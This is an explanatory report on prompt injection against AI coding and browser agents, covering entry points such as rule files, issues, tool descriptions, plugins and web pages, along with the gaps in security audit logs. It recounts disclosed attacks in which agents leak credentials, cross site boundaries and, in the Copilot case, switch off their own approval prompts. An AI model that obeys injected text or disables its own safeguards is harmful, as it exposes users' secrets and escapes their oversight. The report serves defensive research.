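# Prompt injection in AI coding and browser agents, and what security tools and audit logs fail to record

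## What are coding agents and browser agents, and what is prompt injection?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls tools on a developer's behalf. A browser agent, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a user's browser, often in sessions where the user is already logged in. Both kinds of agent read a lot of text that their users did not write, and they act with their users' permissions. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's, and it exploits this combination of untrusted text and user permissions.

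*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides the history of coding assistants into three generations: tools that completed lines of code (from 2020), chat assistants that wrote code on request (from 2022), and agents with access to files, a command line and the web (from 2024). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes browser agents from chatbots that search the web, which mainly retrieve and summarise information. It rates browser agents as higher risk because they can work in the background and complete transactions.

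A developer might ask a coding agent to summarise a ticket, which is a bug report in a project's issue tracker. The agent writes the summary and also opens a file of credentials on the developer's machine. Nothing leaves the machine and no damage follows, but the developer never asked the agent to open that file.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a model plus an ordinary program around it, often called a harness, which carries out the actions that the model's output requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for OpenAI's agent, and Anthropic's *Agent loop*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, describes nearly the same one. With the ticket, it runs like this:

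1. The developer types the request. The harness assembles a prompt from the vendor's system instructions, definitions of the available tools, any standing instructions for the project, and the request itself.
2. The model processes the prompt and outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, read a file, fetch a page or use a service. Here it outputs a call to fetch the ticket.
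3. The harness executes the call and appends the ticket's text to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. Normally the next output is the summary. In the troubling case it is another tool call, to open the credentials file.
5. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no tool call.

The ticket can affect the agent's next action because, after step 4, its text is in the same prompt as the developer's request. Bolin notes that each new prompt contains the old one in full, and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A sentence the agent read early on can therefore influence a much later action.

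Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. As a long session nears that limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. A summary made from both the developer's request and a stranger's ticket also no longer has a single author.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

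Harnesses label what they put in the prompt. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role, and the roles in decreasing order of priority are system, developer, user and assistant. Agents commonly have another role for tool output, which the model is supposed to use as information and never obey. So the ticket arrives with a label, but the label is just another input to the model, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

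Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers have largely solved. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and careless software runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the value separately, so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good engineering practice but do not create a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems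 Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, with the qualifier "if attainable".

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives direct evidence that the style of a passage can outweigh its role tag inside a model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning". With every tag removed, they scored 83%. When the whole conversation was tagged as user text, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Text written in a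 user's style but tagged as tool output also registered mostly as user text. Across 1,000 attempted attacks on agents, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can remove the problem completely. Suppose an ideal observer sees one internal representation from the model and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

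error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they do not overlap at all. At 0 the observer can only toss a coin. At 0.9 the error is still 5%. Only at 1 does it vanish, and for single words it cannot, because the word "open" maps to the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. The authors add that finite training cannot guarantee consistent behaviour across the endless ways of encoding the same content.

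Pant and colleagues assume rather than derive the overlap deeper in the model, where surrounding text has shaped each representation, and they cite the success of existing attacks as support. They rule out a perfect guarantee, but their result gives little indication of how often a well-trained model will fail. They also exempt designs that enforce the separation in other ways: processing trusted and untrusted text separately, strictly limiting which parts of the input can influence control decisions, or using a policy engine outside the model to decide which tool calls may run. For example, a rule in the harness that blocks access to the credentials file would work however badly the model confused the ticket with the request.

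### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types into the model's own input, and indirect when the attacker leaves text in something the agent will read while working, such as a file, an issue or a web page. The ticket is an example of indirect injection. The developer is the victim, but typed nothing unusual and may never have read the ticket.

The direct form of prompt injection was named first. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. Developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a user's input into one string. Willison hoped for an interface that would take the two separately, as a parameterised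 query does, but added a note in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

By then, researchers had shown that the attacker did not have to be the user. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and code-completion engines. They argued that once an application retrieves outside text for a model, processing that text is comparable to running arbitrary code from a stranger. The systems they attacked could do fairly little by today's standards, whereas a current coding agent can use a command line.

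### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a trusted program that someone without authority induces to use its authority for them. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. According to University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had permission to update the system's billing file, but ordinary users did not. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

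The access checks all worked correctly, but the compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and it used the system's authority to do something the user was not allowed to do.

An agent fits this pattern closely. The person who wrote the ticket can only file tickets, but the agent can read whatever the developer's account can read. When it opens the credentials file, the operating system checks the developer's permissions and allows it. A browser agent is in the same position on a website where its user has logged in, because the site receives a valid session and serves the page. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit software security group, notes that many developers let coding agents run with their full permissions and little oversight. An attacker who controls such an agent can do as much harm as one who has taken over the developer's workstation.

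Prompt injection is harder to fix than the flaw in Hardy's compiler. The compiler received a file name in a place meant for file names, and a better design would have had the user hand over the right to write to the file together with its name. A ticket has no fixed place for requests, since any sentence in it might work as one. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage. One rule in the article, taken from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. An agent reading a public ticket would then lose access to the credentials file. It could still write the summary, but it could not fix the bug, because that takes permission to change the code, and much of the appeal of coding agents is that they can do both.

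### MCP, approval prompts and automatic approval

Agents reach many outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to tools and data. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can use MCP to read design documents in Google Drive or update tickets in Jira, an issue tracker. An MCP server, the program that provides this access, can supply read-only data, reusable instruction templates and functions for the agent to call. MCP therefore exposes the agent to text written by strangers and gives it more ways to act on that text. The agent's other protections do not always cover MCP tools. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox that restricts where they can write and whether they can reach the network, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits.

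An approval prompt is a pause in which the harness asks the user's permission to carry out an action. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Reading a file is not on that list, so the developer with the ticket might never see an approval prompt. However, a rule can deny access to particular files in every mode. OpenAI's Codex can similarly be set to ask before any command outside a trusted set, only when an action would leave the sandbox, or never.

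In automatic-approval modes, a second model decides whether to approve the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the user's request or appear to stem from hostile content the agent has read. Auto mode is the default in recent versions for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Codex has a similar option, Auto-review. Some users switch off nearly all checks, for example with Claude Code's bypass mode.

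Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people had stopped reading the approval prompts. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. In a study the company commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command during a coding task. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic is using these figures to support its own default, and the testers weren't risking their own work. But Gumbley and Ryan of the consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, also warn of approval fatigue. If they are right, a log entry showing that the user approved an action is weak evidence that the user considered it.

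### Conventional security tools and the audit blind spot

Most organisations that adopt these agents already run security software designed for people and ordinary programs:

- Endpoint detection and response (EDR) watches processes, files and network connections on a computer for signs of attack.
- Data loss prevention (DLP) looks for sensitive data leaving the organisation.
- Identity and access management (IAM) decides and records which account may use which resource.
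- Security information and event management (SIEM) collects logs from many sources and searches them for suspicious patterns.
- A web gateway filters and logs traffic between the organisation's computers and the internet.
- A code scanner checks source code for vulnerabilities, exposed secrets and risky dependencies.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes the company's own practice, says that traditional security logs "mostly answer what happened", such as a process starting, a file changing or a program attempting a connection. Defenders still have to work out why the agent acted and what the user intended.

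An audit blind spot is a security-relevant event that no log in use records, or that a log records without the details that distinguish it from normal work. The ticket can produce either kind. If no tool on the developer's machine logs file reads, the security logs won't show that the agent opened the credentials file. If EDR does log the read, the entry shows the agent's process reading a file that the developer's account is allowed to read. The same entry would appear if the developer had asked the agent to find out why a login was failing. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need the developer's request, the text of the ticket and the name of its author.

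## How do an attacker's instructions reach a coding agent?

The stranger who wrote the ticket needed only the right to file one. Other routes into a coding agent take more work, such as publishing a tool that developers install, and they usually win the attacker more trust. The attacks that researchers have disclosed since 2025 fall into four classes by entry point:

- files in a repository, including rule files that the agent loads as guidance
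- issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments
- the descriptions and results of tools
- plugins and skills that change after someone has reviewed them

The entry point largely determines who could have written the text and whose permissions the agent was using when it read the text. An investigator needs both facts, but most published classifications of prompt injection treat them as secondary or omit them.

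### Two taxonomies

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot proposed describing attacks on coding assistants along three dimensions. The delivery vector is the route the text takes, which can be direct, indirect, or through the protocols that connect agents to tools. Modality is the form of the attack, which can be plain text, an image or recording, or something that works through the meaning of code. Propagation is whether the attack lasts or spreads. A single-shot attack ends with one interaction, a persistent one leaves behind something such as a changed setting, and a viral one spreads to other repositories, packages or agents.

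Like the ticket, a rule file that a stranger has planted in a repository is delivered indirectly, and its modality is text. But the ticket is single-shot, while the rule file persists because the agent loads it again in later sessions. This matters for auditing because, after a persistent attack, the harmful command may run in a session that contains no trace of the text that caused it.

The paper also ranks attackers by what they can do. The weakest can only place content where an agent will find it, such as in an issue or on a web page. A stronger attacker can publish tools or extensions, and the strongest can also intercept network traffic. The four classes here involve only the first two kinds of attacker. Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 sources and ran no replication experiments. Their categories are more dependable than their numbers, since they count 42 attack techniques in the abstract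 but 31 in the introduction.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its taxonomy, PIAtlas, published in October, sorts injections only by construction, meaning how the wording subverts the model. One of its six classes covers text formatted to look as if it came from a more trusted source. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the text was delivered, what the attacker wanted, and how the attacker found wording that worked. Under this scheme, a poisoned tool description is a familiar construction delivered through a new channel.

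Classifying injections by their text is sensible for testing models or building filters, since the same sentence can turn up in a ticket, a web page or a tool description, but it helps less after an incident. PIAtlas would put two injections with identical wording in the same class even if an anonymous visitor wrote one and a trusted supplier wrote the other. An investigator would look for them in different logs, so an audit has to start with how the injection reached the agent.

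### Repository files and rule files

A rule file holds a project's standing instructions for an agent, such as which coding style to follow or which tests to run. Cursor, an AI code editor, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, both read such files from the project's repository. The repository's owner can write them, and so can anyone whose changes the maintainers accept. A developer who copies a stranger's project also copies its rule file. The agent then treats that file as trusted configuration and acts on it with the developer's permissions. AIShellJack, a test framework that Maloyan and Namiot describe, exploits this trust.

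Better role labels would not solve the problem, because the agent is supposed to obey a rule file. Rule files consist mostly of instructions, so an attacker's instruction stands out less there than it would in a ticket. The agent has no sign of whether its user wrote the rules, read them, or even knows they exist.

Ordinary project files can also be a risk, especially when the agent runs inside an editor with many features of its own. In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI-assisted editors and extensions, including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Junie and Cline. They were collectively named IDEsaster, after IDE (integrated development environment), a code editor with built-in tools. According to The Hacker News (2025), 24 of the flaws had received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The attacks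 combined prompt injection with legitimate editor features, and the results ranged from stolen data to running the attacker's code. Marzouk told the outlet that the most surprising finding was that several attack chains worked against every AI editor tested.

These flaws came from a common assumption that a feature is safe if it is safe when the user operates it. Once an agent can operate it too, anyone who can influence the agent may also be able to operate the feature.

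An attacker could exploit CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in Copilot, by placing text in a code comment or an issue that the developer asked Copilot to examine. Copilot had permission to edit files in the project, including its own settings. The text could lead Copilot to turn off the setting that required approval before it used a tool. Any later injection could then run commands without the user's approval. According to Maloyan and Namiot, nobody had treated the setting as security-sensitive before the disclosure. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly.

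The fix dealt with one setting. The wider weakness is that an agent's permission to edit a project may include permission to edit the rules that constrain the agent. This kind of attack also makes the later evidence misleading to an auditor, because the settings change looks like one of the agent's routine file edits and the absence of approval prompts afterwards looks like the user's own preference.

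Mozilla's 0DIN, which pays researchers for finding flaws in generative AI, showed that the repository need not contain anything malicious. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) dates the demonstration, which used Claude Code, to 25 June 2026. The researchers asked the agent to get an unfamiliar project running. It followed the project's setup notes, met what looked like a routine error, and ran a setup script to fix it. The script fetched a command from outside the repository and ran it, which gave the researchers a reverse shell (a remote command line) on the developer's machine.

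The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* reports that the malicious command was never in the repository, so code reviewers, scanners and the agent itself could not find it there. Checking the repository was therefore not the same as checking what it would run. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* describes three levels of indirection, each of which looks harmless. After the third, the attacker controls the developer's account, including its secrets and code.

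It is debatable whether this counts as prompt injection. OODA Loop's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* uses the term "indirect prompts" but also states that the repository contains no malicious instructions. The agent was still doing what its user wanted, which was to get the project running, and the setup notes explained how. A hurried developer following the same notes could have made the same mistake, and strangers' setup scripts were dangerous long before agents existed. The agent added to that danger by working through the error and running the script without anyone stopping to think about it. A better injection filter would have difficulty preventing this, since no sentence in the repository has to look like an attack. Limiting what a setup script can access would help more.

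### Issues, pull requests and comments

On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open an issue or propose a change. An agent that triages bugs or reviews code has to read these submissions, so their text ends up in the same prompt as the agent's task.

The risk grows when no person is present. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as a contributor opening a pull request. Some projects use it to start an agent, and give that job the passwords and access keys it needs. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed "Comment and Control", an attack on such agents. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

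SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes a different opening in each:

- Anthropic's tool read the title of a pull request. The attacker's text there led it to run commands, extract credentials and publish them as a security finding or a log entry.
- Google's agent read an issue and its comments, and revealed an API key (a secret that gives a program access to a paid or private service).
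- GitHub's agent read an issue that contained text hidden from human readers. This attack needed some help from the victim, who had to assign the issue to Copilot. In the other two cases the job started automatically.

Guan's post, which ThreatCluster reproduces, describes the Claude Code case in more detail. The review tool copied the pull request's title into the prompt. It then started the agent with no limits on its tools, in a process that inherited the job's environment, where automated jobs commonly keep their secrets. The project's maintainers had thus unknowingly let an outsider's text direct an agent that had access to their credentials. The stolen credentials were the ones they had set up to power the agent.

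This is another confused deputy attack, but unusually, the attacker did not need a server to receive the stolen data. The agent posted it on GitHub, where the attacker could read it. A network log would show an automated job on GitHub communicating with GitHub.

OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, the separate copies of a repository in which outside contributors normally work. The pull request route therefore threatens mainly projects that have changed that default, or whose attacker already has some privileges in the repository.

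All three vendors confirmed the problem. Anthropic rated it critical and paid $100, Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 and classified it as a known architectural limitation. The researchers also bypassed protective layers that GitHub had placed around the running Copilot agent.

The fixes were narrow. Google added warnings to the agent's system prompt but left its tools unchanged, so security still depends heavily on the model following the warnings. Anthropic blocked one command that the attack had used. Guan argues that the company should instead have allowed only the tools that a security review requires. Guan did not attempt a full bypass after Anthropic's change, so the claim that the method still works there in principle is based only on the design. The argument is still fairly good, because blocking one command leaves every other command available, and reviewing code does not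 obviously require an open-ended command line.

VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* reports that none of the vendors assigned a CVE or published an advisory. If so, an organisation that checks its installed software against vulnerability lists would have found no entry for this attack.

### Tool descriptions and tool results

Agents also take in text through their tools. Before the agent starts work, an MCP server provides a name and description for each tool it offers, which the model uses to choose a tool for the request. The server later returns the results of the agent's calls. The server's operator writes the descriptions, but the results can contain text from anyone who can add to the underlying data, such as the author of a ticket.

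Microsoft (2025) uses the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions placed in a tool's description. Users do not normally see these descriptions, but the model reads them. Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a description that led an agent to hand over cloud credentials during an apparently ordinary tool call. The agent relied on the description as documentation and used the developer's own access to fetch the credentials.

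Vendors do not intend agents to give these descriptions much weight. Damianakis and Psounis summarised several vendors' documents into a ranking of the channels a model reads. Tool definitions written by an application's developer rank high, but descriptions from MCP servers and tool results have no authority. A model probably cannot apply that rule strictly, because it relies on a tool's description to know when and how to use the tool. It has to follow the part that explains the tool and refuse anything beyond that, and separating the two takes judgement.

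Reviewing a tool's description before installation isn't enough either, because a third party who hosts the server can change its tool definitions later. Some researchers call this a "rug pull". Maloyan and Namiot describe a proposed remedy, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which would give each tool a cryptographic identity and tie its definition to a specific version. This would expose later changes, but it wouldn't protect against a description that was malicious from the start, or against malicious instructions in a ticket that a legitimate server returns.

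Hostile results are probably the harder problem, since the server may be working as designed. In Toxic Agent Flow, an attack that Maloyan and Namiot review, an attacker files an issue on GitHub and a developer's agent reads it through GitHub's MCP server. The server's access token also covers the developer's private repositories. The server does not require confirmation for each file, so the text of the issue can lead the agent to read private data and disclose it, for example in a pull request. The user sees no approval prompt because the agent's settings already permit reading. The failure lies in giving one token access to both private repositories and issues that strangers can write.

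A July 2026 disclosure concerned the official MCP server for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) explains that instructions hidden in a pull request could make a reviewer's agent retrieve sensitive information with the reviewer's own permissions. One of the Comment and Control attacks also used a pull request, but the agents had different permissions. An automated job has whatever secrets its maintainers gave it, while a reviewer's agent can potentially reach everything the reviewer can. In a large company, that may include projects that the author of the pull request has no right to see.

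The reviewer of a pull request sees a formatted page, while the agent receives text that the page does not display. The same was true of the issue that misled Copilot in Guan's research. If a log entry only links to the pull request, an investigator who follows the link would see the harmless version. To explain what the agent did, the log must contain the exact text the agent received.

Some attacks in this class don't change the visible output. Maloyan and Namiot cite Log-To-Leak, a framework in which injected text induces the agent to pass information to a logging tool. The data leaves through that tool, and the user can still get a good answer to the original question.

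### Plugins and skills that change after review

A skill is a packaged set of instructions for a particular kind of task. A plugin can combine skills with commands, scripts and connections to MCP servers. The publisher writes all of this, and anyone who later gains control of the publisher's repository can also write it. The agent trusts this content because of a decision the user made once, at installation.

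According to Red Hat (2026), plugins for Claude Code run outside any sandbox and inherit all of the user's permissions. Their components can also call one another. For example, a skill can invoke a command that calls a script that contacts an MCP server, and the user approves none of these steps separately. Without further precautions, reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever its repository contains at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs it afterwards. Maloyan and Namiot compared the extension systems of Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor and Codex and found that only Copilot's had any outside review, through its marketplace.

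The standard precaution against later changes to a plugin's code is pinning. A marketplace reviews one snapshot of the code and records its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies the snapshot. The agent is then supposed to install only that snapshot.

On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that four leading coding agents did not enforce the pin. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports the flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the reviewed snapshot but did not check what it had written to disk. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, which would run with the user's full permissions. If the plugin had been installed from a trusted marketplace, the attack worked without the user clicking on anything.

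Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that the agent would report a clean installation at the pinned commit. This is worse for an auditor than a missing entry, because the installation record would name the version that reviewers had approved while the disk held different code, and the record would still match the marketplace. The remedy is a short check after installation, in which the agent compares the code on the disk with the pinned commit and stops if they differ.

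By 21 September, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code, and OpenAI had fixed it in version 0.146.0 of Codex. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had declined to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR says marketplaces cannot fully fix the flaw themselves, because the agent resolves the pin.

Some of AIR's framing deserves caution because it sells a marketplace and a filter for agent plugins, and AIR says in its report that customers using them were not affected. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, although it had already published two reports on the same subject. In one, AIR published a malicious skill and, by its count, gained control of more than 26,000 agents. In the other, it counted 925 existing skills, affecting 134,000 agents, that were open to hijacking through the repositories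 behind them. The flaw itself is better supported than AIR's own figures, since two of the four companies changed their software in response.

Plugin4Shell also differs from the attacks in the other classes because it does not depend on deceiving the model. A replacement plugin might contain hostile instructions for the model, but it can also contain a script that runs directly. In that case, the session's prompts and responses could contain no sign of the attack, so an organisation that recorded everything its agents read would still need to know exactly which code it had installed alongside them.

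| Entry point | Who can write it | Why the agent trusts it | Authority at risk | What researchers showed | What vendors changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository files and rule files | The repository's owner, or anyone whose change the maintainers accept | Rule files count as configuration, and setup notes appear to be part of the task | The developer's account | Copilot could switch off its own approval prompts; a clean-looking repository gave 0DIN remote control | Microsoft made automatic approval depend on an explicit user action |
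| Issues, pull requests and comments | On many public projects, anyone with an account | The agent's task is to process this text | The secrets of the automated job, or the developer's account | Comment and Control extracted credentials through three vendors' agents | Anthropic blocked one command; Google added warnings to the prompt; GitHub classed the issue as a known limitation |
| Tool descriptions and results | The server's operator for descriptions; anyone who can add to the data for results | The model needs descriptions to choose tools, and results answer its own calls | The developer's account, or the token the server holds | A poisoned description exposed credentials; hidden text in an Azure DevOps pull request used the reviewer's access | A proposed interface would fix tool definitions to a version, but would not stop hostile results |
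| Plugins and skills that change after review | The publisher, or whoever takes over the publisher's repository | The user approved the installation, and a pin appears to guarantee the version | The user's account | Plugin4Shell let unreviewed code install under a reviewed version's pin in four agents | Anthropic and OpenAI issued fixes; Microsoft had not by 21 September 2026; Google declined |

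## How do an attacker's instructions reach a browser agent?

A browser agent reads text written by strangers on nearly every page, while a coding agent reads it when it opens a file or a ticket. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements showing that third parties, such as advertisers and embedded services, appear on 92% of web pages. The median site among the thousand most popular includes 66. These third parties also load others, so a site's owner often does not know who supplied everything on the page.

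Suppose the developer from the earlier example opens the ticket in a browser, with webmail open in another tab, and asks the browser's agent to summarize the ticket. The stranger who wrote the ticket can't read the mail, but the agent may be able to. Browsers have had a rule for thirty years that keeps those two tabs apart, but it wasn't designed with agents in mind.

### The same-origin policy

That rule is the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. It stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give the standard definition of a page's origin:

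origin = (scheme, host name, port)

The scheme is the protocol, such as http or https, and the port is a number that identifies a service on the host. The browser lets a script read a page's data only if the page's scheme, host and port all match the script's own. Two pages in different folders of one site share an origin, but the http and https versions of a page have different origins, as do a site's addresses with and without "www".

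The policy also covers frames, which are pages embedded inside other pages. Many advertisements and payment forms are embedded in frames. A hostile advertisement can run code in its frame, but that code cannot read the page around it.

The same-origin policy does not stop a user from knowingly moving data between origins, for example by copying an account number from a bank's page into a form on another site. An agent doesn't fit neatly into the category of either user or software. It is software and may move data without the user's knowledge, but it reads and types as a user would.

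The agent loop makes such transfers easy because text from the webmail stays in the agent's history while it works on the ticket, so the model processes both together. If the agent then writes part of an email into a comment on the ticket, the browser doesn't block it, because no script has accessed data across origins. This is the confused deputy problem again, since the agent uses the developer's access to the mail on behalf of the ticket's author.

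Iqbal describes a similar loss of information within a single page. A browser tracks which frame each element belongs to and what the element can do. For example, a link can navigate and a button can submit a form, while a heading can do neither. Most harnesses convert the page into plain text or a screenshot before the model sees it, so an advertisement and the site's own checkout button both reach the model without that information. Websites also strip executable code from users' comments before publishing them, but this doesn't remove injections written in ordinary English, because they contain no code.

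Attackers have three broad ways to exploit this. They can put instructions in content that the agent reads, use the agent to carry data or authority from one site to another, or install software that sends the agent instructions as if they came from the user. A single attack may combine the first two, as the ticket that leaks an email would.

### Instructions in page content

The simplest attack needs only text on a page that the agent will read. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reports two early cases. In Perplexity's Comet, text invisible to a person could redirect the agent when it processed a screenshot. In Fellou, another AI browser, the attack could begin when the agent navigated to a hostile site. Brave reported the Fellou flaw in August 2025 and the Comet flaw on 1 October, and published both on 21 October. Brave makes a competing browser, but it gave enough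 detail for its rivals to check the findings.

An attacker can reach a browser agent without owning a website. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Anyone who knows an email address can send a message to it, so an agent that helps with the inbox has about as little control over who writes to it as a coding agent that triages public tickets.

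Some attacks mislead the agent about its situation. In BioShocking, which the security company LayerX disclosed in June 2026, a web page undermined the agent's assumption that it was acting in the real world. The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw in Atlas, while Anthropic attempted a patch.

Vendors have mostly responded by training models to resist injections and by limiting where agents can go. Anthropic, for instance, blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, including banks. Blocking helps even when the model fails to resist an injection, but only on the sites Anthropic has listed. An inbox is at least as sensitive as many bank accounts because it receives password resets, but a user who wants help with email cannot block it.

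WebMCP, a proposed browser interface, lets a website offer tools that a visiting agent can call instead of working out which buttons to press. The site writes the tools' names and descriptions, so a hostile site could put instructions to the agent in them. MCP servers carry the same risk, but a developer chooses to install a server, whereas a user may reach a hostile site by following a link.

### Carrying data from one site to another

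How much damage hostile text can do depends partly on what else the agent can reach. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested this on seven products at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026. They tested one of the seven, ChatGPT Atlas, both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages.

The researchers built small websites about a fictional Alice. The outer page stated that Alice likes cats, and a frame inside it, loaded from another domain, stated that she likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. An answer that included horses showed that the agent had read the frame. They used similar pages to test whether agents could read other tabs, hidden text and passwords, and whether the agents would type into a form when the user or the page itself told them to.

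| Browser agent | Read a frame from another site? | Read a tab from another site? | Typed into a page when the user asked? | Followed plain instructions on the page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, after a January update | No |
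| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

A "yes" means that the agent did it at least once. The researchers recorded a "no" only after at least three failed attempts in fresh chats. A "no" may therefore reflect a technical barrier or only a model's refusal, which more persuasive text might overcome. Firefox had a technical barrier, because its "Summarize page" button gave the agent the text of the outer page with no indication that the frame existed.

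A browser agent is dangerous when it can both read another site's content and act on a page. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all do both. The authors argue that, for these products, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

They completed the attack on Atlas with a simplified injection, getting the agent to carry text from a frame to the page around it and from the page to the frame. Theft by the frame is more worrying. Many sites that hold private data refuse to load in a frame on another site, but many sites show other companies' advertisements in frames, and a hostile advertisement could use the agent to read the page around it.

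For Chrome, Claude and Comet, the study established only the preconditions, because those agents refused the test page's plain instructions, which the researchers had not tried to make sophisticated. Wang and colleagues later used more carefully written injections and induced transfers between sites in both Comet and Atlas, though they ran only three trials for each pairing of sites and model. Comet's refusal in the Washington test is therefore probably a poor predictor of how it would respond to a determined attacker.

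An agent can carry the user's authority, as well as data, from one site to another. A hostile page might lead it to submit a form on a second site where the user is logged in, and that site would receive a valid request from a valid session. Claude for Chrome had the most power to do this because it could run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed it changing an outer page on instructions from a frame, but the demonstration did not include a working injection and required the user to confirm. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords that the screen showed as dots.

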